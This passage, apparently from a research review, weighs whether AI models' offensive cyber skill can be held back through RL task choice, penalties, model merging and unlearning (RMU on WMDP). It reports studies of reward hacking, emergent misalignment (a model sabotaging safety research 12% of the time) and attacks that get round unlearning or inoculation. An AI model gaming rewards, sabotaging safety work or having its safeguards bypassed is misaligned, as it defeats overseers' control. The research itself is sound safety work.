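Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench operations. Comparison with Opus 5, which had much the same stated approach to cyber training, shows that these low scores were at least partly because Sonnet 5 was less capable overall. Testing only Sonnet 5 could therefore make leaving out cyber training look more effective than it is.

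### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5 closes less of the gap as the tasks move from finding a flaw to taking over a program. It found something in nearly the same number of OSS-Fuzz programs as Mythos 5. But it reached the top mark, control of what the program executes, on only 4 targets, and the next mark down on 6 more. Mythos 5 reached the top mark on 13. These counts are small for a test with about 830 targets, so the 31% is a rough figure.

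The Firefox 147 test has larger numbers and shows where Opus 5 fell short. Anthropic gives half marks for controlling a register, a small storage location inside the processor, and full marks for a working exploit, so we can see how often a model that controlled a register went on to produce a working exploit. The figures for Mythos Preview come from *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on that model.

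| Model | Release | At least halfway | Full exploit | Finished once halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 84% | 72.4% | 86% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |

Opus 5 got halfway slightly more often than Mythos Preview did three months earlier, but was much less likely to finish. Opus 4.8 usually got halfway but almost never finished. So the two families of models differ mainly in the last part of the task.

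Anthropic interprets the half marks as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. This seems mistaken, or at least loosely worded, because the test supplies the crashes. A model still has to work out which crashes are useful, which takes some of the same judgement as finding vulnerabilities, but gaining control of a register is already a step in exploitation. The half marks make more sense as evidence that Opus 5 can do the early steps of exploitation but has trouble with the late ones.

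OSS-Fuzz does test the ability to find flaws, but the near tie there may partly reflect a ceiling. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and the later Mythos 5.1 all scored between 78.7% and 80.0%. The remaining fifth of the targets may contain flaws that are very hard to reach under the test conditions, in which case the scores would hardly show a real difference in the models' ability. Models could evidently still improve at finding flaws, since Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic claimed in November that Mythos 5.2 was better at discovering vulnerabilities.

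Even with that caveat, finding flaws seems hard to separate from general problem-solving. Opus 4.8 found flaws in 38.5% of the targets, and Opus 5 found them in more than twice as many, again without deliberate cyber training. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, since it lets all Opus 5 users search source code for vulnerabilities.

Exploitation may be easier to separate from general skill, because it varies more between models that are about equally good at other things. The clearest case is Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released after Opus 5. On Anthropic's general capability index, which combines many tests into one number, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, well within the margin of error. Yet Mythos 5.1 produced 222 full exploits in the 410 runs of ExploitBench, against 132 for Mythos 5, and succeeded in 98.0% of attempts on Firefox 147. It did no better than Mythos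 5 at finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz. Something in its training improved exploitation much more than its average performance on everything else.

### Similar results on simulated networks

Opus 5's weakness at exploitation made little difference on AISI's cyber ranges. AISI tested an early version and judged it similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts.

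On the better-defended "Doing Life", it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model, but it completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", the industrial range, but it completed more steps there on average than Mythos 5. Only Mythos Preview had finished that range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The most likely reason is that these ranges rarely require an attacker to develop new exploits. AISI builds them around weaknesses common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to notice these weaknesses and link them over many steps. A model that is good at long tasks and knows ordinary system administration can complete much of a range, even if it would struggle to take over a modern browser.

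Anthropic's CyScenarioBench results don't fit this explanation very well. The test also consists of long operations, but Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap. It may require more specialised skill than AISI's ranges, or mistakes may matter more because it includes responsive monitoring and simulated employees. AISI's ranges record signs of an attack, but nobody acts on them. Anthropic also used only nine CyScenarioBench challenges, so two or three that happened to suit Mythos 5 could account for much of the difference.

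The cyber range results are probably the more sobering ones for a developer. AISI judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it has gained access. Many organisations have networks like this, and an attacker may not need a novel exploit to break into one. Holding back exploitation skill would therefore protect well-maintained targets more than badly maintained ones.

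Anthropic added other protections to Opus 5 despite its lack of cyber training, because the model came close to Mythos 5 on some tests. These safeguards are much like those on Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general users. They include a monitor that examines the model's internal activity and a second model that decides whether to block a conversation.

### Why Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are not an ablation

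Anthropic's figures can't establish that avoiding cyber training weakened Opus 5's offensive skill. The last column of the first Claude table therefore can't be read as a set of retained shares, with Opus 5 as the model without cyber training and Mythos 5 as the model with it. Commentators have come close to reading it that way. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes Opus 5's weaker offensive skill partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training, which may well be right.

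The models probably differ in size. Anthropic sold Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, and Mowshowitz associates the Mythos models with the qualities of a bigger model. A larger model may be better at the last steps of exploitation whatever its developer trained it on, perhaps because it retains more obscure technical detail. If so, size explains some of the gap that appears to come from cyber training, and the shares in the table are too low.

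Opus 5 is also six weeks newer than Mythos 5, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. It may have benefited from better general training that Anthropic did not yet have in June. A model trained at the same time as Mythos 5 and in the same way, but without cyber tasks, could have scored lower than Opus 5 did.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 was also less willing to cooperate with misuse than any other model it tested. Switching off the external safeguards for a hacking test doesn't remove a tendency to refuse that the model learned in training. However, refusals can't explain much of the Firefox gap, because a refused attempt would get no marks and Opus 5 got at least half marks almost as often as Mythos 5.

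The most basic problem is that the comparison requires a model with known cyber training, and it is unclear how much Mythos 5 had. Anthropic makes no statement like the one about Opus 5 when it introduces the cyber results for Mythos 5.1. This may mean that the Mythos models were trained on hacking tasks, but The Decoder reports that AISI increasingly sees such skill as a by-product of general progress. If that is true of Mythos 5, then neither it nor Opus 5 had deliberate cyber training, and the gap between them must have some other cause.

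Even so, the comparison is useful evidence about how closely the two kinds of skill are linked. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equally good overall, scoring 160.7 and 159.5 on Anthropic's general index. Opus 5 was worse at completing exploits but better at CoBench, an internal debugging test in which a model looks through old code, logs and messages to find the cause of a real engineering problem.

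Writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, was one of the few difficult programming tests on which Mythos 5 led. It passed 85.3% of the complex checks, and Opus 5 passed 80.9%. Compilers and exploits both require low-level knowledge, so Mythos 5 may have been better at low-level tasks in general. If so, it would be harder to hold back exploitation skill without also making a model worse at compilers, operating systems and other software that works close to the hardware. One test is weak evidence, but a developer could easily check this by giving both models more low-level tasks.

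### Opus 5.5 and the disappearing gap

The gap in exploitation between Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models closed in September 2026, when the company released Claude Opus 5.5, two months after Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test the company reported. Opus 5 had completed about half of the Firefox exploits and a quarter of the ExploitBench runs, so Opus 5.5 must have become much better at the late steps that had held Opus 5 back.

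Opus 5.5 also improved at other things. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts it at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and describes one tester who used it to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day. Its cyber skill therefore rose to the level of the strongest Mythos model at about the same time as its general skill improved.

This could have happened in at least two ways. Anthropic may have stopped avoiding cyber tasks, in which case Opus 5.5's results don't show how much of the skill comes from general training. Or the company may have kept to its approach, and general progress may have been enough. In the summary of its Opus 5 results, Anthropic says it did not specifically train that model for cyber tasks. The equivalent summary for Opus 5.5 contains no such statement, which fits either explanation.

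If general progress was enough to produce exploitation skill, leaving out cyber tasks delayed that skill only briefly. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so a model in the cheaper line would have caught up with Mythos 5's exploitation skill within 15 weeks. The delay would still help defenders who are rushing to repair old software, but a developer would have to keep finding new ways to hold the skill back as each generation of models improved.

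## Whether the design of reinforcement learning tasks can limit what a model learns

When setting up reinforcement learning, a developer can leave out hacking tasks, and also decides what earns a good score, which tools the model can use, and whether to penalize some actions. These choices can greatly change how a model behaves. There is much less evidence that they limit what it can do, partly because ordinary programming tasks reward much of the same work as hacking tasks.

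### One update, step by step

In a typical update, the model makes several attempts at the same task and the environment scores each one. If the task is to fix a bug, the score might be 1 when the repaired program passes a set of checks and 0 when it doesn't. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The basic policy-gradient formula is:

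change in weights = learning rate × average of (advantage × gradient of the attempt's log probability)

The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The advantage sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, use a common method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others in its group:

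advantage = (score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

An attempt's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps, so the update makes every step of a successful attempt more likely. In the example of the program that doesn't check the length of a customer's name, suppose that in both successful attempts the model first entered a very long name, watched the program crash and traced the cause, while in the six failures it edited the first line that looked suspicious. The score depends only on the patch, but the update also makes the model more likely to provoke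 a crash and trace its cause, as a tester does when looking for unknown flaws.

Steps that make no difference to the outcome appear about equally often in successes and failures, so their effects on training roughly cancel out over many tasks. Training therefore mainly strengthens the steps that separate good attempts from bad ones, which in debugging often include finding the flaw. A developer could weaken this effect by telling the model which line is faulty, but this would produce a worse debugger.

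### Which tasks to include

We expect leaving out hacking tasks to slow the growth of offensive skill without stopping it, because the remaining tasks reward some of the same steps. Consistent with this, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in exploitation without the security material. Leaving out hacking tasks should have little effect on a model's willingness to hack, because a model that never practises hacking doesn't learn to decline it either.

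*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports a similar result outside security. The developers trained separate copies of their largest model on search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged them. None of the copies practised the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the merged model scored 46.1% on that test, up from 37.8% before reinforcement learning. The copies did get some related practice, however, since the office-work copy ran code and shell commands and the reasoning copy solved some short programming problems.

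When the tasks have less in common, the gains may not carry over at all. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small model to answer questions using a search tool. The model could solve 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after training, given 64 attempts at each. Hacking is much closer to programming than mathematics is to search, so the first result is probably the better guide.

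### Scoring a patch, a crash or an exploit

The scoring rule determines which steps an attempt must contain to score well. The effects in this table follow from the policy-gradient formula, and none of these studies compared the three rules directly.

| What earns a good score | What the model must do | Expected effect on skill | Expected effect on willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch that passes the checks | Locate, understand and repair the flaw | Better at finding flaws, with little practice at exploitation | Little change |
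| An input that crashes the program | Find a flaw and a way to reach it | Better at finding flaws, through more direct practice | More ready to probe software |
| An exploit that takes control | All of the crash task, then control memory and get past defences | Better at every step, including those programmers seldom need | More ready to attack |

Research on other subjects gives mixed support to the hope that a model rewarded only for patches would learn some of the pieces of an exploit but never learn to join them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), practice at problems with three to five linked parts helped only if the model had already seen some two-part examples in fine-tuning, even though it could do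 each part without them.

In other experiments, however, models learned to solve problems beyond those they had trained on. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved larger puzzles and used combinations of steps they had not practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of linked problems raised its accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, compared with training on the original single problems.

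The difference seems to depend on whether the model has practised joining steps. A modern programming model has done this a lot, because developers train it on long tasks where each step depends on the one before. Withholding complete exploits would therefore probably protect less than the *OMEGA* result suggests. It might still help with steps that have no close equivalent in ordinary programming, such as getting past memory defences.

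### What the model can see and use

A developer could give the model only source code and an ordinary test runner, and leave out compiled programs, the specialist tools for reading them, and networks of other machines. This should limit the model's practice at the steps where attackers need those things. It should have little effect on the model's willingness to take those steps, although a model that has never used a live network in training may be less inclined to explore one.

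*K2-Horizon* provides some evidence that models don't automatically learn to handle a particular interface. In Terminal-Bench, the model works in a live terminal session, where a command can hang. Before reinforcement learning, the model got stuck in 12.9% of attempts, sending interrupt or exit commands for at least five turns in a row. Reinforcement learning on other tasks changed the form of these loops but not how often they occurred. They disappeared only in the final round of fine-tuning, when the model learned from worked examples. By analogy, a model that had never used a debugger on a compiled program might handle one badly at first.

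But the same project also shows why such limits may be fragile. Its developers varied the names and settings of tools and the wording of instructions during training, so that the model would not depend on one setup. Customers want this flexibility because their tools differ from the developer's, but it should also make it easier to connect the model to security tools it has never seen. The final fine-tuning fixed the loops without any change to the reinforcement learning environments, so an outsider could presumably use fine-tuning to teach the model a missing interface.

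### Penalties for offensive steps

Developers can also subtract points when a model takes an offensive step. Penalties can change a model's behaviour quickly. While training the office-work copy, *K2-Horizon* penalised tool calls that were malformed or named a tool that didn't exist. The share of attempts containing such a call fell from 32.2% to 0.1%, with almost all of the drop occurring within 30 rounds of training. The copy's score after penalties rose by 21 points, but only 11 of those points came from doing the tasks better.

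A penalty on exploits would probably reduce a model's tendency to write them much more than its ability to. The update makes exploits less likely in situations like those in training, but doesn't have to change the model's knowledge of computer memory. The penalty also applies only when the model attempts an exploit, which may almost never happen in an ordinary programming environment. If the developer adds hacking tasks to provoke more attempts, the model may learn about hacking from them.

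Earlier steps present a different problem. A developer who penalised a model for crashing programs would also be penalising careful debugging.

### Combining security and usefulness in PurpCode

PurpCode is the most direct attempt among these studies to build security into the scoring rules used to train a programming model. Liu and colleagues wanted a model that writes secure code and won't help attackers. They first fine-tuned it on examples that reason through relevant security rules, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 143,000 prompts. Some prompts tried to draw out insecure code or help with an attack, and others were normal programming problems or basic security questions.

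Each kind of prompt had its own automatic check. A code analyser looked for insecure code, tests checked whether programs worked, and another language model judged whether an answer helped an attacker or refused a harmless question. The model learned to exploit the first version of the reward by giving answers with no code, which therefore contained no insecure code. Liu and colleagues then gave the full point on security tasks only to answers that contained secure code, and gave refusals 0.8.

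The table shows scores for the 14-billion-parameter version. SafeCoder is an earlier method of training models to write secure code, and Liu and colleagues applied it to the same starting model. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Measure | Before | After learning rules | After reinforcement learning | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
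| Secure code that also works (CWEval) | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| Safe replies to adversarial requests | 96.1 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| Harmless cyber requests answered | 90.1 | 93.9 | 97.9 | 26.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 48.8 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 59.0 |
| Basic security questions | 97.9 | 97.9 | 98.2 | 97.6 |

The PurpCode model became more careful without refusing more often or losing much programming skill. SafeCoder scored similarly on CodeLMSec but answered only about a quarter of the harmless cyber requests, so how a developer balances these goals matters a lot.

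The jump on CodeLMSec seems to overstate the improvement in secure programming, though. On CWEval, which also requires the code to work, the score rose only from 48% to 52%. All the CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 tasks, so the improvement may be a single task.

PurpCode also offers very little evidence on whether offensive skill can be separated from general skill, because Liu and colleagues did not test whether the model could exploit anything. The training might even have improved its ability to find flaws. The model learned to avoid weaknesses by naming the one a request might lead to, and the prompts came from code containing 90 kinds of weakness. That knowledge would also help someone review another person's program for flaws.

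### New abilities or more reliable ones

How much a developer can achieve by choosing tasks also depends on what reinforcement learning does to a model. Some researchers think it mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, while others think it creates new abilities.

The usual way to test this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k with a large k is closer to measuring what the model can do at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics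 test with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. In most cases, the original model had reached the answer by valid steps at least once. Guessing is even less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

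The policy-gradient formula may explain the result. The model learns only from its own attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it always fails. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the model makes eight attempts per update, fewer than 1% of updates will include a success. Training on a stronger model's answers doesn't have this limit, and Yue and colleagues found that it can add new ways of reasoning.

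Zhai and colleagues argue that the conclusion doesn't hold for models that use tools over several turns. They trained two copies of a model on the same 200 questions, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating expert solutions. They then counted how many of 100 test problems each copy solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Type of problem | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
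|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the linked searches, the model solved five problems after reinforcement learning that it couldn't solve before, and failed one that it had solved. That's a small difference, and two equally able models would differ by at least this much about a fifth of the time. The contrast with imitation is more convincing, since the reinforcement learning copy solved nine problems that the imitation copy couldn't and failed only one that the imitation copy solved. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already had, which is closer to Yue and colleagues' view than the headline result suggests.

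*K2-Horizon* reports a larger effect. The specialist's pass@1 on the office tasks it was practising rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and its pass@32, the share of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts, rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain was in reliability, but the specialist also solved some tasks that it had previously failed on all 32 attempts. A language model graded these tasks, so some of the change could come from learning what the grader rewarded.

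Whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities is still disputed. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the limits of the original model remain largely in place, while *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving a model's performance on sub-tasks it can already solve. For long tasks, the two views may differ little. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete all ten about 35% of the time. A user would see this as a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

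If reinforcement learning mostly adds reliability, a model trained without hacking tasks would hack unreliably but still have much of the skill. An attacker could partly make up for this by trying repeatedly, because it is usually obvious when an exploit has worked. An exploit that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Developers would then have to concentrate on the pretraining text, because the ability would come from there.

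If reinforcement learning creates abilities, leaving out hacking tasks could keep some hacking abilities from forming. But programming tasks would also create abilities, and some of those might combine into hacking. The choice of tasks is not sufficient on its own to limit hacking skill, whether or not reinforcement learning creates abilities. If it does, developers have more reason to control that choice carefully, particularly for the late steps of exploitation.

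### Steering what a model generalises

A model can learn a broad lesson from narrow training. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant it was, both from the code and from the reason for writing it.

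Flawed coding environments can have the same effect. In reward hacking, a model gets a good score in a way the developer didn't intend, for example by making tests pass without fixing the program. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it in real environments where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time.

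Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated almost constantly. This is a form of inoculation prompting, in which a developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't adopt it as a general habit. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with an instruction saying that it always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the model later answered in English but still used capital letters.

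A developer could try this with hacking by including an instruction in every hacking exercise that the model is working for an authorised security team. The model might then be less inclined to attack anything without that instruction. But these experiments mostly measure behaviour, so they give only indirect evidence about skill. The model that answered in English could still write Spanish when asked. A model inoculated against hacking would presumably still be able to hack, and anyone who guessed the instruction might get it to do so.

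Reward hacking may be more directly connected to offensive skill. A model that tampers with its own tests has found a weakness in software and used it to get something it wasn't supposed to have, which is a simple version of what an attacker does. A developer who removes every security task but leaves environments that are easy to cheat may still reward some offensive steps. None of these experiments measured whether cheating in training makes a model better at exploiting other software.

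### Training specialists and merging them

Some developers now train several specialist copies of a model and combine them, which raises the possibility of leaving out the cyber specialist. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI trained nine specialists for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of effort. It then trained a single student model to take over their skills. The student attempts a task and gets credit for choices that the specialist for that domain and effort level would favour.

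None of the three domains is cybersecurity, so Moonshot had no separate cyber specialist to omit, and any security tasks would have been mixed in with the others. K3 still found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, but it failed to produce working exploits on 75% of a set of tasks that involved gaining higher privileges through an operating system's kernel. According to an account of Moonshot AI's technical report, the reasons included choosing a poor strategy, getting stuck in unproductive debugging and submitting work without testing it. A better coding specialist would probably fix some of those problems without any cyber training.

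*K2-Horizon* merged its specialists' weights directly. Each specialist differs from the original model by small changes to the weights, and the merge combines these changes. For most weights, it averages the changes if several specialists changed the same weight, and keeps the change in full if only one did. The merge takes a few minutes, so a developer with a cyber specialist could quickly make one merged model that includes it and one that doesn't.

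*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that merged models scored about the same as a model trained jointly on both sets of tasks, though the test was too small to detect modest differences. All the trained models solved between 12 and 16% of the test tasks, compared with 6.6% for the original model.

None of these studies tested what happens when a developer omits a cyber specialist, so any prediction is an inference from other subjects. The *K2-Horizon* results suggest that a specialist's skills also help the merged model on tasks outside that specialty. On a test of finding information on the web, the search specialist scored 62.5% and the merged model scored 68.1%, so the other specialists probably helped. The improvement on Terminal-Bench came without any specialist for that test. A model merged without a cyber specialist would likely still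 get better at finding flaws because of its coding and tool-use specialists. It might miss more of the later steps in exploitation if no other specialist had been trained on them.

Even a partial effect could be useful, because merging would let the developer keep a full version for vetted security teams without paying to train two models from scratch.

### An experiment that would isolate the environments

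To measure the effect of the reinforcement learning tasks alone, a developer could start several training runs from the same saved model and change only the environments:

- ordinary programming tasks, with flaws to repair
- the same tasks with the memory and security repairs replaced by equally difficult ones
- the first set with some tasks replaced by ones that reward finding a flaw
- the first set with some tasks replaced by ones that reward a complete exploit, in a closed test system

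Each run would need the same number of attempts, the same amount of computing and tasks of similar difficulty, since a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. The developer would repeat each run several times to see how much the results vary by chance. Further runs could change the tools or add a penalty, with only one change made at a time. Another pair of runs could start from a model whose mid-training data contained no security text, which would separate the effects of the two changes that Moonshot made together.

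The tests would have to measure finding flaws separately from exploiting them, and include private programming tasks and long tasks unrelated to security. They would also have to count refusals separately. Reporting pass@1 and pass@k with a large k would show whether the training tasks changed how reliably the model succeeds or what it can do at all. Every model would then get the same small amount of further training on hacking, to see how long any difference lasts.

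If models trained only to repair software flaws found them as well as models rewarded for finding them, choosing different tasks would do little to limit that skill. If models got better at writing full exploits only when rewarded for it, and the gap remained after further training, a developer could withhold that skill during reinforcement learning.

Outsiders could run a small version of this. The *K2-Horizon* team has published its reinforcement learning software and saved models from every stage of training. The models saved at the end of mid-training would be the best place to start, because the final fine-tuning used examples generated by Kimi K3 and another model, and those examples could have passed on some of the two models' hacking skill.

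## Removing cyber knowledge from a model's weights

Developers can try to remove a skill from a trained model by editing its weights. This is called unlearning, and it takes far less computing than training a new model, so it could also deal with material that a pretraining filter missed. Several methods can now lower a model's score on written hacking questions to near that of random guessing, with little change in its average score on general tests. There is much less evidence that any of them can remove a model's ability to exploit programs while preserving its ability to debug them.

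### The WMDP questions

Most research on unlearning cyber knowledge uses the same test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The experts who wrote the questions tried to cover knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge without revealing the dangerous knowledge itself. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random would score about 25%.

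Of the 1,987 cyber questions, about 880 ask the model to interpret material such as a short function, a network packet or assembly code (the elementary instructions a processor carries out). Another 454 cover breaking in and what an attacker does afterwards, and mostly test knowledge of well-known attack tools. The rest cover background knowledge, gathering information about a target, and other parts of finding flaws and preparing exploits. Li and colleagues chose mainly offensive topics because removing defensive knowledge would hurt people with good reasons to use it.

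### How RMU scrambles a subject

The same paper introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which researchers still use as a benchmark for later methods. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model until its activations on hacking text are useless to the later layers, while its activations on ordinary text stay about the same.

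This requires a collection of text to forget and a collection to retain. For the first, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "fuzzing" and "firmware extraction". They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content and kept those that scored at least 9. For the second, they used Wikipedia articles. The training then minimises a loss with two parts:

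forget loss = average over hacking tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c × u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here t is a token, M_updated(t) is its activations at one chosen layer of the model being edited, and M_frozen(t) is its activations at the same layer of an untouched copy. u is a random direction, written as a list of random numbers whose squares sum to 1, and it stays fixed throughout. c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets how much the retain loss counts. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists.

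Suppose each token had two activations instead of thousands. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target for hacking text is (6, 8). In one training step, the software runs a hacking passage and a Wikipedia passage through the model. A token in the hacking passage has activations (1, 2), so its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61. A Wikipedia token has activations (3.1, 1) in the edited model and (3, 1) in the frozen copy, so the squared distance between them is 0.1² = 0.01. With α at 100, the total loss is 61 + 100 × 0.01 = 62.

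The software then changes the weights slightly to lower this total. At this point, that mostly moves the hacking token towards (6, 8). Moving the Wikipedia token a full unit from its old position would raise the total by about 100, which steers the training towards changes that affect only hacking text. The software repeats the step with new passages. In one of the models, the activations on the text to forget became very large after about 200 steps.

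The direction is random because it hardly matters. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards those typical of a novice, until Li and colleagues found that the effect came from making the activations large. They also found that they only needed to change the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers are unchanged, so they probably still hold much of the model's knowledge of hacking but receive inputs they can't use.

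### What RMU removed and what it damaged

Li and colleagues used RMU to remove both biology and cyber knowledge from three open models. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and the computer security and college computer science scores come from two of its subjects. All figures are percentages, given before and after removal.

| Model | WMDP cyber questions | MMLU, all subjects | College computer science | Computer security |
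|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 50 → 49 | 65 → 45 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 63 → 57 | 84 → 46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 64 → 67 | 80 → 58 |

The models lost about four fifths of their advantage over random guessing on the cyber questions, while their overall MMLU scores fell by only 1 or 2 points. Li and colleagues also tried three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, which removed less cyber knowledge and harmed general performance much more. The changes in computer science scores are small enough to be due to chance, since that subject has only about 100 questions.

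Yi-34B's score on MMLU's computer security questions, however, fell from 84% to 46% after RMU. These are introductory questions that someone learning to protect a network might ask. The drop barely affects the MMLU average because computer security makes up a tiny part of the benchmark. If RMU damaged debugging just as badly, the average might not show that either.

Using Wikipedia as the text to retain may explain some of the damage. Li and colleagues had also collected ordinary material on databases, operating systems and systems programming, but they left it out because RMU worked better when the text to forget and the text to retain were very different. When the two were similar, the model tended to relearn what RMU was meant to remove. For cyber, this suggests that hacking and systems programming use overlapping activations. Leaving the programming material out also meant that the retain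 loss gave programming very little direct protection.

RMU did more than stop the models from giving the answers. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the answers from the edited models' activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack that searches for a string of text that will make a model answer a forbidden question. The attack succeeded on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, while the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, this comparison used only one cyber question. Further training on hacking text also restored the WMDP score.

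*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that models edited in this way malfunction when a harmless question contains even one word from the forgotten subject. This could leave legitimate users with gibberish, since programmers use many such words innocently. "Dependency injection", for example, is a routine way of organising code, but "injection" also names a family of attacks.

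### Later methods on the same questions

Researchers have since improved on RMU's scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tries to confine the changes to directions that ordinary text doesn't use. It reports that two small models scored lower on the cyber questions than they did with RMU, and slightly higher on MMLU. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and redirects the activations while the model runs. This lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 43.1% to 26.5% on the cyber questions and from 58.9% to 58.1% on MMLU. This method can only protect a model that stays on the developer's servers.

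*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful comparison. It tests RMU and eight other unlearning methods on three recent open models, along with the paper's own method, REX, which deletes part of the model. The table shows the results for RMU, REX and PDU, which, like RMU, edits the existing weights. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the model has to work through in writing.

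| Model | Method | WMDP cyber questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | none | 57.6 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| | RMU | 27.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| | PDU | 42.4 | 81.9 | 76.0 |
| | REX | 28.2 | 80.7 | 83.2 |
| Intern-S2 | none | 58.9 | 85.0 | 87.1 |
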